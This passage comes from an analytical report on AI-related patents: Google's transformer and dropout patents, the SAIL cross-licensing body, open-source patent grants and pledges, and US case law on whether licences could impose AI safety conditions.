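Most of these claims describe generating text, so they fit using a model better than training it. In ordinary training, a model processes complete texts rather than writing them step by step. Reinforcement learning is an exception because the model writes many answers during training and learns from their scores.

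The obvious way to avoid the claims is to build a network without attention. State-space models, such as Mamba, process text with a running memory, and diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once. The leading developers have so far mostly stayed with attention. A network that mixes in a few attention layers might still be covered, because a claim to a network "comprising" certain parts also covers networks with additional parts.

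### Dropout, mixture of experts and LoRA

Other well-known methods are easier to avoid. Dropout, which Google patented, switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. The patent should expire in 2033 or soon afterwards. Developers can avoid it by training without dropout, as several developers of large language models have done. These models process most of their training text only once, so memorisation is less of a problem.

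Google also has patents on a form of mixture of experts, in which a network sends each token to only a few of its many "expert" parts. This greatly reduces the computing needed for a model of a given size. The first of these patents should expire around the end of 2037. The basic idea dates from 1991, so Google can claim only newer ways of carrying it out. To avoid the patents, developers can choose experts by a different rule, or build an ordinary model and pay more to run it.

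Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained model to a new task by training a small number of added weights. If a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA keeps these fixed and trains two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. The two grids have 65,536 weights in total, 256 times fewer than the original. Microsoft, whose researchers invented LoRA, applied for a patent in 2021, and a patent on that application would expire in 2041. Developers could avoid it by retraining all the weights or using one of several other kinds of add-on.

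An owner who withheld licences for all three methods would mostly make AI more expensive. Companies with the largest budgets would cope best, and losing LoRA would most hurt the small firms and academics who adapt other people's models.

### Who owns AI patents?

Worldwide grants of AI-related patents rose from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023, according to *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study for the Japan Patent Office. A few large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent, Samsung and Sony, own a significant share.

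*Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that China accounts for 74 percent of the AI patents filed between 2010 and 2024. But filings are a poor guide to what Chinese companies could block. Calvin and Leung explained in 2020 that most technology patents in China were "utility" patents, which need a smaller inventive step, undergo less scrutiny and last only ten years. The government also paid researchers to file, whatever the merit of the invention. Kasap finds that China trails the United States and Japan in triadic families, which are inventions filed at the American, European and Japanese patent offices. Companies usually pay to file in all three only when they think an invention is valuable.

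The patent counts don't match the companies' positions in AI either. OpenAI started patenting late and had only a few patents by 2025, for things such as generating code and connecting models to outside software. Anthropic's models are far more advanced than IBM's, but Anthropic supplies about 0.3 percent of the patents that qualify for SAIL, the new patent-sharing body, compared with IBM's 60 percent.

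Most AI patents would be of little use for restraining AI in general, because they concern particular uses. Kasap found that patents mentioning an application, such as medical diagnosis, or a function, such as computer vision, are much more common than patents on techniques alone. The owner of a patent on detecting tumours with a neural network can keep competitors from using that method in hospitals, but can't use the patent to restrict language models. One good claim on next-token generation could be more useful for restraining AI in general than thousands of such patents.

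Kasap's interviewees said that owners generally don't enforce AI patents aggressively. Large companies tend to build networks of partners, and fight over patents mainly when they sell competing physical products, such as cars or medical devices.

### Why laboratories keep training methods secret

Calvin and Leung noted that the disclosure a patent requires is a drawback for companies that value secrecy, and this seems especially true of training methods. A laboratory that keeps a method secret might stay ahead for a year or two, which may be as long as the method is useful. A patent would last much longer, but it would be hard to enforce, because a finished model may show little sign of how its developer trained it.

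Features that customers can see are better candidates for patents, since competitors will copy them anyway. Patent Leaderboard lists a Google patent from September 2025 on language models that generate "intermediate textual analysis" before their final text. That sounds like a reasoning model, but a patent's claims, not its title, determine what it covers.

Google also applies for patents on some training methods. For example, the patent database IPqwery lists a 2025 DeepMind filing on "weight averaged rewarded policy training". Google has less to lose from disclosing its methods than a start-up does, and it already pays to maintain a large defensive patent portfolio.

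Some inventors publish a method instead of patenting it. Ding and Soricut (2019) did this with a variant of the transformer in which each token attends only to its neighbours. They posted *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site for such publications, under a licence that lets anyone share the text.

A company that keeps a method secret risks someone else discovering and patenting it. US law usually lets the company keep using the method if it was already doing so commercially in the United States at least a year before the patent owner filed or published. An activist's patent on a training method might therefore restrict newer competitors but not the most advanced laboratories.

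### Are AI methods too abstract to patent?

In the United States, the main obstacle for AI patents is the rule that nobody can patent an abstract idea. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as the middleman in a financial deal. Courts now ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive beyond ordinary computing. This test is difficult for AI methods to pass because most of them are mathematics that runs on standard chips.

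The Federal Circuit first applied this test directly to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show in each region. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable unless the patent discloses an improvement to the machine learning itself. Retraining a model on new data did not count as an improvement, because machine learning normally involves retraining. If other courts follow this ruling closely, many of the application patents in Kasap's count could be invalidated.

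Patents on the methods themselves have better prospects. *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025) concerned DeepMind's application to patent a method of training a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. A board at the patent office had rejected the claims as abstract. A panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, reversed this because the method improved how the model worked. The office then made the decision binding on its examiners and updated their guidance. But the panel left in place a separate finding that the claims were obvious, so DeepMind still didn't get its patent. Courts don't have to follow the patent office, so a judge could take a stricter view of a patent granted under the new guidance.

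The transformer patents look safer than Recentive's. They describe a particular network architecture, and *Attention Is All You Need* reports that it was "more parallelizable" and took much less time to train than earlier networks. A defendant could answer that the speed came from removing recurrence, the step-by-step processing in older networks, and that Google's broad claims do not require removing it. A court might then decide that the claims do not include the improvement.

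How a claim is drafted also matters. In *Claiming the Attention Layer*, a guide for people patenting transformers in biology, Baek distinguishes claims on what a model does from claims on how it does it, and says that the first kind may secure broad coverage. Those claims are also likely to be more vulnerable to a challenge under *Alice*. Anyone who wants to use patents to restrain AI therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because a narrow claim on one mechanism is easier to defend but also easier to avoid.

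European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents. The European Patent Office lets almost any claim that mentions a computer past this exclusion, but when it judges whether the invention is inventive enough, it ignores features that don't help to solve a technical problem. A network that monitors heartbeats can pass this test, but a better general-purpose network is harder to patent unless its design takes account of how the computer works internally. In 2022 an appeal board at the office refused a patent on a sparsely connected network for similar reasons. Google has still sought to patent the transformer in Europe, and *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (European Patent Office, 2023) records one of its applications.

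The United Kingdom has moved closer to the European approach. Emotional Perception, a British company, wanted to patent a neural network that recommends music by how similar it feels to the listener. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program, but that the company's claims were not excluded because they also involved hardware. The court abandoned the stricter test that British courts had used since 2006 and sent the case back to the patent office to decide the remaining questions, such as whether the invention was obvious. More AI applications in Britain should now avoid exclusion as computer programs, though many may still be rejected on those other questions.

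China's patent office has become more open to patents on AI methods. Under its guidelines, an algorithm that improves a computer's internal performance, for example by using memory more efficiently, can be eligible even if the claim isn't tied to one application. Since January 2026, examiners have also had to check whether an AI invention violates the law or public morals. One example of a violation is a self-driving car that decides whom to protect based on pedestrians' age and sex.

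### Challenges based on earlier work

Even if a method is eligible for a patent, the patent is invalid if earlier public work, known as prior art, already disclosed the method or made it obvious. AI researchers publish so much, and so quickly, that a defendant will usually have plenty of prior art to search. Kasap reports early evidence that courts and patent offices invalidate AI-related patents more often than other patents. His interviewees suspected that patent offices grant AI patents too readily.

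Before Google first filed for a patent on the transformer, other researchers had already combined attention with older kinds of network. The examiner of Google's 2020 patent considered, among others, a February 2017 paper by Daniluk and colleagues, in which a recurrent language model uses separate keys and values to attend to its earlier outputs. That paper could be used to challenge the patent, because the patent's broad claims do not rule out recurrence. But the examiner granted the patent anyway, and a US court will invalidate a patent only on clear and convincing evidence, which is harder to provide when the examiner has already considered the best objection.

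The decoder-only family seems more vulnerable. Google first filed for it in October 2017, four months after *Attention Is All You Need* described a decoder with masked self-attention. A challenger would argue that dropping the encoder was an obvious next step, since language models had long predicted the next word from the preceding text. In the US, inventors' own publications don't count against an application filed within a year, but only two of the paper's eight authors are inventors on the decoder-only patents, so Google might have to show that the relevant parts of the paper came from those two.

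Most European countries have no such general grace period. This affects dropout, whose inventors published a paper in July 2012 and first filed for a patent that December. Even in the original transformer patent family, the June 2017 paper would count against any European claim that depends on material Google added in its second filing that August.

Google's early patents can also make later ones harder to get. According to Prosecution Insights, an examiner quoted the original transformer description against another Google application, on generating output from a sequence of tokens. Neither owners nor activists can extend their control indefinitely by patenting small variations.

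A company sued for patent infringement will normally deny infringing and also challenge the patent's validity. Singular Computing, a small chip designer, sued Google over the processors it builds for AI. In January 2024, Singular's lawyer asked a jury for $1.67 billion while an appeals court in Washington considered whether its patents were valid (Brittain and Raymond, 2024). The companies settled later that month. Defendants can also challenge validity at the patent office, where the standard of proof is lower than in court, but since 2025 the office has turned away many more of these challenges, which makes existing patents somewhat more dangerous to AI companies.

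### How much of a frontier model could an owner block?

The table divides training and serving a leading language model into ten steps. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether the owner of one patent family could stop US companies from carrying out each step.

| Step | Patent position | Could one owner block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering text | Many narrow patents | No |
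| Splitting text into tokens | The usual method dates from 1994 | No |
| Building the network from attention layers | Google, until 2038 | Possibly |
| Sending tokens to experts | Google, until about 2037, for some forms | No, but avoiding it costs more |
| Adjusting weights by gradient descent | Decades old | No |
| Spreading training over many chips | Several owners, including Google | Unlikely |
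| Fine-tuning on human preferences | Main method published in 2017 | No |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | New filings and many secrets | Unclear |
| Generating answers token by token | Google, until 2038 | Possibly |
| Making generation faster and cheaper | Many owners and many methods | No, but avoiding some methods costs more |

On this count, an owner could plausibly block two steps out of ten. The fraction depends on how the steps are divided, and it understates the importance of these two, because a company cannot serve today's models without them. Google is the owner in both cases. Suppose its best claim has an even chance of covering models as companies run them, and an even chance of surviving a challenge. Google would then have about a one in four chance of winning on that claim, and a better chance if it sued on several patents at once.

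An activist or a small nonprofit has no comparable position. Google is unlikely to sell these patents, and it could not withhold the method from everyone without giving up its own language models. Outsiders could more easily buy patents on the other steps, but those would mostly let them raise costs. Their best chance of controlling an essential method might be to own a patent on one that replaces the transformer, since a patent filed in 2026 would last until 2046. They would have to recognise the method's importance before the large laboratories did.

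## What do the AI industry's own patent pool and pledges permit?

Google could probably do more than any other company to restrict language models with patents, but many large owners of AI patents have licensed them to one another, released software under licences that include patent rights, or promised not to sue. This makes it harder to restrain AI with patents, because an owner usually can't add conditions to permission it has already given.

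### Who belongs to SAIL

Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded SAIL in April 2026 and sit on its board. eBay and TD Bank joined as board observers, and the payments company Block and the design-software company Figma joined as ordinary members. Canon later became an observer, and Fujitsu is the newest of the eleven members.

SAIL's founders wanted to speed up AI development. In its launch announcement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) describes its members as "clearing the way for rapid AI development". It expects some of the many new AI patents to end up with patent assertion entities, which would sue developers and divert money from research. John Amster, whose firm Jamster Capital runs SAIL day to day, also co-founded RPX, which protects businesses from such suits.

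Membership costs $25,000 a year at every level, according to Mondaq, though early-stage companies may get a discount. The fee doesn't include help with lawsuits, so a member sued by an outsider has to pay for its own defence.

Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI have not joined SAIL. No Chinese company has joined either, although Linda Biel, a managing director at Jamster, told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled out admitting one but did not want companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up a similar body.

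Google's absence matters most. SAIL gives its members no rights under the transformer patents, so Google could still sue any of them.

SAIL's published totals overstate its holdings in AI. It claimed more than 33,000 patent families at launch and over 62,000 once Canon joined. Canon, which makes cameras and printers, is unlikely to own 29,000 families on foundation models. The totals seem to count everything the members own, and most of that falls outside the licence.

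Using LexisNexis data, Scherer estimated in April 2026 that IBM owns 60.2 percent of the patents likely to qualify for the licence, Microsoft 31.7 percent and Anthropic 0.3 percent. He gives no figure for Meta, but these shares leave at most 7.8 percent for Meta and the remaining members together. Only 1.7 percent of Meta's portfolio would qualify, compared with 41.2 percent of Anthropic's much smaller one. Canon and Fujitsu joined after this estimate, so IBM's and Microsoft's shares may now be lower.

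Anthropic receives far more patent rights than it gives. IBM and Microsoft get rights to few patents in return, but they may care more about avoiding disputes or making it harder for patent assertion entities to acquire useful patents.

### What members license to one another

Members keep their patents and give each other permission to use them in one field. Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) explains that the membership agreement defines this permission in three steps.

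The first step covers nearly every patent, on any subject, that a member owns or has the right to license during its membership. The agreement calls these Subject Patents. A company with no patents can join on the same terms, but it must license any it acquires later.

The second step defines the field of use, which the agreement calls Covered AI Technologies, as foundation models and the software and services that support them. A foundation model must be trained on broad data at scale, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and be able to support specific applications without complete retraining. A model that can only identify tumours would probably fail the second requirement. But the agreement doesn't specify how much data counts as "at scale" or how many tasks make a wide range, so members may disagree about less obvious cases.

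Supporting software qualifies if it was designed or substantially modified mainly to train or adapt models, test or monitor them, connect them to other software, or keep them safe or under human control. The agreement excludes hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications and versions of a model built for one domain.

The third step selects the Subject Patents that someone would infringe by making, using or selling the technology in that field, and members license only these. The test also covers claims that combine the technology with an ordinary product that has other uses, so a claim to a language model running on a standard computer could qualify even though the agreement excludes hardware.

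Suppose Alder joins SAIL with five patents. The table shows which ones it would probably have to license to other members.

| Alder's patent | Does the licence cover it? |
|---|---|
| A cheaper way of training a language model | Yes |
| A test that finds dangerous answers | Yes, because it is a way of testing models |
| A chip that runs models faster | No, because it is hardware |
| A chat window that displays sources beside each answer | No, because it is a user interface |
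| A model adapted to read X-rays | No, because it serves one domain |

Microsoft's LoRA method would fall in the first row, since it is a way of adapting models. If Microsoft gets its patent, it can't withhold LoRA from other members for use with foundation models, but it could still refuse Google or OpenAI.

The licence also covers continuations and other later patents derived from an earlier application, even if the patent office grants them after the owner has left SAIL.

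The exclusions leave members some room to steer AI. For example, Genentech could refuse to license a patent on a particular medical application. Each member also decides whether and how to license non-members, so it could set safety terms for them. To protect their position in licensing disputes, the members agreed not to cite SAIL's zero royalty as evidence of what a patent is worth or whether a court should grant an injunction.

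### Is SAIL a patent pool?

Lawyers disagree about whether SAIL is a patent pool. The law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as apparently the first patent pool for foundation models, and the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk also call it a pool. Scherer contrasts it with a pool because members pay an annual fee instead of royalties. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* reports that the AI industry had no official pool or collective licensing programme before SAIL.

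Under a broad definition, SAIL is a pool because several owners license their patents together, but it works more like a large cross-licence. DVD manufacturers could get their licences from one office, whereas SAIL doesn't sell licences to outsiders, who have to join and license their own patents in return or negotiate with each member separately.

SAIL cannot write safety terms into each new licence, as a central office that controlled all the patents could. Its members have already licensed one another, and they keep control of their patents outside the group.

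Some commentators have also compared SAIL with the market for standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that a product must use to meet a technical standard such as 4G. CMS points out that no standards body was involved. Developers don't need SAIL's patents to meet any standard, and the largest operate without a SAIL licence.

### Why SAIL can't control deployment

According to Mondaq, each member grants the others a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it cannot revoke, and forgives past infringement that the licence would now permit. The licence remains in force if the owner sells the patent, and it can survive the owner's bankruptcy.

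This would be a problem for a nonprofit that wanted to buy patents and withhold them. If it bought one of IBM's patents on training models, it could not enforce that patent in the covered field against companies that IBM had already licensed through SAIL, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but it could still sue Google or OpenAI. It would therefore handicap some developers and not others, regardless of their safety records.

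SAIL also can't expel a member for reckless behaviour. The agreement lets it end a membership or suspend a licence only for a change of control, defensive suspension, withdrawal, non-payment or breach of certain warranties that members gave when they joined. A termination on any other ground is void.

A defensive suspension has four possible triggers:

1. A member sues another for patent infringement over technology in the covered field.
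2. A member challenges the validity of another's licensed patent, except in response to such a suit.
3. A member gives an outsider material help with either kind of case.
4. The US government puts a member on a restricted-party list, and continuing its licence would violate US export controls.

The first three grounds concern litigation. A suspension on one of these grounds begins thirty days after the patent owner gives written notice, unless the member ends the case within that time. A member may still sue if it is willing to lose its licence while its own patents remain licensed to everyone else.

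Only the fourth trigger depends on who the user is, and it takes effect immediately. But it gives SAIL no discretion, because the government decides whom to list. The suspension lasts only while both conditions hold. A military contractor that built dangerous AI would keep its licence unless the government listed it.

The second condition may also make this trigger rarer than it looks. US export rules exempt published patents, and a licence on its own transfers no secret knowledge, so a company could be on a list while its SAIL licence remained legal. Export rules might block software or technical help from another member, but this would not depend on the patents.

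### What if SAIL required a safety audit?

Suppose SAIL's members amended the agreement in January 2030 to add a fifth trigger. A member would lose its licences if it released a model that had failed an independent safety audit, and would get them back once the model passed.

The amendment would need to say who performs the audit. Members can see from court records whether another member has sued, but a developer might keep a failed audit secret. SAIL would need an approved list of auditors and a duty to report results to SAIL. It would also need a rule for developers that skip the audit, because otherwise skipping it would be safer than failing it.

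Imagine that the AI developers Alder, Birch and Cedar are members, along with Elm, a bank that uses AI models but doesn't release any. Alder and Birch joined in 2026, and Cedar in 2028.

**Birch votes against the amendment.** A member that votes no can keep the licences it received under the old terms. Mondaq lists this as an exception to the rule that a member loses its licences when it leaves, so Birch may have to leave to use it. Either way, Birch can release a model that fails the audit without losing those licences, so any developer that expected to fail would have good reason to vote no.

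**Alder votes for the amendment but changes its mind.** Alder has paid its fees for more than three years, so it can withdraw voluntarily and keep its licences to patents whose earliest filing date came before it left. It has paid SAIL only about $100,000. Withdrawing would free Alder from the audit condition unless the amendment made that condition survive withdrawal. Alder would have no licence to inventions that members filed for after it left, so the disadvantage of leaving would grow as newer methods replaced the old ones.

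**Cedar votes for it and then fails.** Cedar has paid for less than three years, so it loses all its licences if it withdraws, and SAIL suspends them if it stays. Cedar is the only one of the three developers that the amendment clearly binds. Even so, its model can keep running until another member sues and shows that the model infringes a valid patent.

If a member sued Cedar, Cedar's patents on core methods would still be licensed to that member, so Cedar could countersue only over things outside the covered field, such as chips or user interfaces. SAIL's one-sided terms could therefore make a safety condition easier to enforce than an ordinary cross-licence would.

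Elm stays a member because it releases no models, so the audit doesn't burden it. Over time the membership might shift towards companies like Elm, which the audit was not meant to influence.

Non-members would lose nothing, because they have no SAIL licences to suspend, but an audit requirement would give them less reason to join. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a developer's annual cost of membership would rise from $25,000 to just over $2 million. A small developer might prefer to risk a patent suit. OpenAI and Google have so far stayed out even without an audit requirement.

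Amending the agreement after companies have exchanged licences would therefore accomplish little. A new body that required audits from the start could avoid the problem with dissenting members, and could let departing members keep their licences only if they continued to pass the audits. But it would need the support of IBM and Microsoft, which together own about 92 percent of the qualifying patents in the April estimate. Both have already licensed these patents to the other SAIL members, so they could use them as leverage only against companies outside SAIL. A joint plan to do that might also violate competition law.

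SAIL might still make AI safer by letting its members share safety methods. Its licence covers testing tools, safety mechanisms and oversight, so any member can use another's patented safety methods for free when working on foundation models. A member that patented a good way to detect dangerous behaviour, for example, could not stop other members from using it in that work. This makes safety measures cheaper to use but doesn't require anyone to use them.

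### Patent rights in open-source software

Companies have also licensed patents for free by releasing software under open-source licences. Under the Apache License 2.0, one of the most common, everyone who contributes code explicitly grants all users a free, worldwide patent licence to make, use and sell the software. The licence covers any of the contributor's patent claims that its code necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the software it was submitted to. A company that contributes one component to a larger program can therefore license a patent on the combination as well.

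The grant is "irrevocable (except as stated in this section)". The exception is a form of defensive suspension, under which a user who sues someone, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses its own patent licences for that software. The grant does not depend on whether the user behaves safely.

Google released TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, under this licence in 2015. It did the same with Tensor2Tensor, which contained the code for the original transformer. Anyone who runs Tensor2Tensor therefore has a strong argument that Google has licensed the patent claims the program necessarily infringes. Google can change the terms for future versions or stop publishing them, but this does not affect copies people already have.

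Google's patent licence covers only the software it released, so it doesn't cover a company that writes its own transformer from scratch. Many developers use PyTorch, a rival toolkit that started at Meta, and PyTorch's licence does not mention patents. A developer that adapts Google's code could also face a dispute over how much it can change the code before the patent licence stops applying.

Under Apache 2.0, only contributors to the software license their patents. If a small company publishes its own version of the transformer under Apache 2.0, its users get a licence under that company's patents but not under Google's. The licence on AI software is therefore a poor guide to whether a third party could sue over it.

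Some other open-source licences are less clear about patent rights. Microsoft published its LoRA code under the MIT License, which permits people to use and sell the software but does not mention patents. Users could argue that this permission implies a patent licence, since Microsoft would otherwise be inviting them to infringe, but the scope of an implied licence is harder to predict than that of an explicit one. Newer licences written for AI models, such as OpenMDW, include explicit patent terms.

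Companies also release trained models under Apache 2.0. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under this licence. OpenAI asks people to follow a usage policy, but its patent grant contains no exception for misuse. If OpenAI regretted the release, it could stop distributing the models, but it could not withdraw the patent rights of people who already had copies.

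The Open Invention Network (OIN), which protects Linux from patent suits, was the model for SAIL. OIN's thousands of members license their patents to one another for use in a list of software packages called the Linux System. OIN adds packages as open-source software changes. If a listed package used a patented AI method, members could run that package without risking a patent suit from one another, but the OIN agreement would not permit them to use the same method in unlisted software. SAIL's definition is broader in this respect because it covers a type of technology, not particular programs.

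Canon participates in both bodies. According to Open Invention Network's *Canon is the World's Largest & Most Advanced Patent Holder*, which promotes the network's revised arrangement, OIN 2.0, the company has more than 80,000 patents. It strongly protects its distinctive core technologies and cross-licenses more widely used ones. A company with this strategy has little reason to withhold patents on widely used software, so the patents it would most readily share are often the ones a plan to restrain AI would need. The patents it keeps to itself would mostly affect its own products.

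OIN members can also lose their protection if they sue over the Linux System, but that protection does not depend on what they use Linux for. A member that leaves OIN cannot simply cancel the licences it has already given for existing software. Like SAIL, OIN was designed to stop a company from collecting free licences for years and then leaving to enforce its own patents.

### Google's and OpenAI's pledges

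In its 2013 Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge, Google promised not to sue people who develop, distribute or use free and open-source software, but only over patents that it lists. The first ten concerned MapReduce, a way of processing large amounts of data on many computers. The pledge would not protect a company whose language model ran on proprietary software, even if Google added the transformer patents to the list.

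Google said this promise was binding for the life of the patents and that it would require any buyer to honour it. A nonprofit that acquired one of the listed patents would therefore have no more power to restrict open-source software than Google did. Anyone who sues Google over patents, or profits from such a suit, can lose the promise's protection.

Google's statements that it holds its other patents defensively are much weaker, because they describe a policy that Google can change. A developer might argue in court that it relied on those statements when it built its product, but it would need to show that Google had led it to believe it would not be sued. General remarks about Google's patent policy would probably not be enough.

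OpenAI went further in 2024 by pledging to use its patents only defensively. The pledge applies as long as the other party doesn't threaten or bring a claim, help others to do so, or engage in activities that harm OpenAI or its users. The last exception is unusual because it covers conduct other than legal claims, which makes it the closest thing to a safety condition in any of these arrangements.

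Suppose a criminal group used one of OpenAI's patented methods to build a tool for stealing from ChatGPT users. OpenAI could argue that its pledge no longer protected the group, because the group was harming OpenAI's users. If the group instead stole from people who had never used ChatGPT, the pledge's exception for harm to users might not apply, because it does not mention harm to the public. The exception might also not apply to a company that used the method to build a dangerous biological model, even if the damage were much greater.

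The exception is also vague enough to serve OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI doesn't define harm, and a competitor that took its customers would harm it in an ordinary business sense. A court might reject that interpretation, since the promise would then protect almost no one who competes with OpenAI, but a start-up might not want to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

OpenAI did not call its pledge irrevocable, so it has more freedom to withdraw the pledge than Google has with its listed patents. It might try to cancel the pledge for new users at any time. For existing users, the outcome could depend on estoppel, which can prevent a patent owner from suing people who reasonably relied on its promise not to. A company that had spent two years building a product around a patented method would have a better case than one that had just started. OpenAI also didn't specify whether a buyer of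 the patents would be bound by the pledge.

OpenAI's promise to the users of gpt-oss is firmer than the pledge, because OpenAI can't revoke the Apache grant when a user harms it or anyone else. A user who misuses gpt-oss keeps its licence to the patents that the models necessarily use, while a competitor that builds its own model has only the pledge.

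## What conditions can a patent licence lawfully impose, and on whom?

None of the AI industry's patent pools and pledges makes permission depend on whether a company's AI is safe, so a licence that does would have to be new. US law gives a patent owner a lot of freedom to set terms for the companies it licenses, but very little power over the people who buy from those companies. The effect of a safety condition therefore depends on whether a developer supplies its AI as an online service, as a file for a particular business, or as a free download.

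### Refusing to use or license a patent

The Eastern Paper Bag Company owned a patent on a bag-making machine that it never used, apparently because it didn't want to replace its existing machines. When the Continental Paper Bag Company used a similar machine, Eastern sued. In *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against Continental and held that patent owners may leave their inventions unused. It did not decide whether a court could refuse an injunction if the public interest called for it.

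Section 271(d)(4) of the Patent Act, which Congress added in 1988, bars courts from denying a patent owner relief for infringement because the owner "refused to license or use any rights to the patent". In *The Strategic Use of Licensing*, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission argue that the provision does not exempt refusals from competition law, but they think one owner's unconditional refusal will rarely break that law.

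Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a patent owner's motives for a refusal matter. Kodak refused to sell parts to independent firms that repaired its machines. One court presumed that an owner may withhold patented parts, but upheld a finding that Kodak's patents were a pretext, because Kodak had also withheld unpatented parts and had not been thinking about patents when it refused. In a similar case about Xerox, the Federal Circuit declined to consider motives. A nonprofit that refused to license anyone would face little risk under either approach, since it would have no business to protect. An AI company that used a method itself but withheld it from competitors would be in a weaker position.

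The agencies see a possible exception where an owner stops licensing a competitor after years of cooperation. On that view, imposing strict terms from the start is safer than tightening them later. The agencies also note that if a court forced an owner to license, the owner's moral objections to a particular licensee would make it harder to set a fair price.

A plan to withhold a patented method for twenty years would be more exposed to compulsory licensing in Europe than in the United States. The Paris Convention, an international treaty, lets countries grant compulsory licences if the owner has not worked the invention within three years of the patent's grant or four years of its filing, whichever is later. The owner can defend itself by giving legitimate reasons for not working the invention, but it is unclear whether a belief that the invention is dangerous would count. Authorities rarely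 grant these licences.

### Limiting what a licensee may sell

In the 1930s, radios and cinema sound systems used the same kinds of patented amplifier. AT&T owned the patents and shared control of them with General Electric and the Radio Corporation of America in a patent pool. The pool licensed about fifty manufacturers to make amplifiers for home use only, and AT&T's subsidiaries kept the cinema business. One licensee, American Transformer, sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures, which leased them to cinemas. Both companies knew the licence did not allow this, and they ignored the notices on the amplifiers.

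In *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a licensee infringed by knowingly selling amplifiers for a use its licence didn't cover, and that the buyer, which knew this, also infringed. Justice Brandeis wrote that such a sale had the same effect as a sale by a company with no licence. The Broad Institute relies on this rule to ban gene drives in its CRISPR licences, and a licence that allowed an AI method in hospitals but not in weapons would rely on it too. German law also lets a patent owner assert its patent against a licensee that breaks a limit in the licence.

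Justice Black dissented because he thought that General Talking Pictures owned the amplifiers and should have been free to use them as it liked. He also warned that patent pools could gain the power to "direct and censor the ultimate use" of everyday goods. Supporters of an ethical AI pool want roughly this power, though they would use it for different reasons.

The Court did not decide what would have happened if American Transformer had been allowed to make the sale and the buyer had then ignored the notice.

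### What ends at the first sale

Patent exhaustion, which ends a patent owner's control over an item after an authorised sale, largely determines which conditions a licence can impose and on whom. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc* (2008), LG had licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used its patents on ways of managing a computer's memory and data traffic. In a separate agreement, Intel promised to warn its customers that LG's licence did not cover computers that combined Intel chips with other companies' parts. Quanta received the warning but built such computers anyway, and LG sued.

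LG argued that selling the chips could not exhaust its method patents, because a method cannot be sold. The Court answered that a product can embody a method. Intel's chips contained everything inventive in the patents, had no reasonable use except in computers that would carry out the methods, and needed only standard parts to do so. Selling them therefore exhausted the patents. If method patents could not be exhausted, owners could avoid exhaustion by describing their machines as methods. LG also lost because it had not limited Intel's right to sell. The agreement containing the warning provided that a breach of that agreement would not end the patent licence.

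In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a patent holder sells a product, its patent rights in that product end, however clearly it restricts what the buyer may do. Lexmark sold printer cartridges about 20 percent more cheaply to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark could not use its patents to stop them. It might be able to sue its customers for breach of contract, but the companies that refilled the cartridges had no contract with Lexmark. The Court also held that sales abroad end U.S. patent rights in the same way as sales in the United States.

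This ruling overturned a line of cases that began with a restriction much closer to a safety rule. Mallinckrodt made a device that delivered a radioactive mist to patients' lungs, and marked it for single use. In 1992 the Federal Circuit held that Mallinckrodt could enforce this limit through its patent if the limit was otherwise lawful. Since 2017 a patent owner in that position has had to rely on contracts or medical regulators instead.

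The Court still allows a patent owner to limit its licensees, because licensing someone to make a product does not transfer ownership of any item. It gives the example of a manufacturer licensed to sell computers only for non-commercial use. If the manufacturer sells one to a firm that it knows will use it in business, the sale is outside the licence, and the patent owner can sue both. If it sells one to a student who promises not to use it for business and later breaks the promise, the patent owner cannot sue the student for infringement, and the manufacturer can sue only for breach of contract.

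A licence for AI should therefore restrict what the developer may supply and to whom. If the licence allows the developer to sell only models that have passed the test, the patent owner can sue the developer for patent infringement for selling an untested model. But the owner cannot sue a customer for infringement for breaking a promise to test the model, even if the licence allowed sales only to customers who made that promise.

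Selling a product in the European Union with the patent owner's consent generally exhausts the patent throughout the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A sale outside the area does not, so a European owner can still block imports that a US owner could not. German courts have also traditionally held that selling a machine does not exhaust a patent on a method the machine performs. The buyer instead has implied permission to use the method, which a contract may narrow, so a limit on how buyers use a patented method might be more enforceable in Germany than in the United States.

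### Misuse and expiry

Patent misuse is a defence to an infringement claim. It applies when the owner has used the patent to gain control over something that the patent does not cover. For example, a company that sold film projectors tried to make buyers show only its own films, and in 1917 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the restriction. An owner found to have misused a patent cannot enforce it against anyone until it has ended the practice and its effects.

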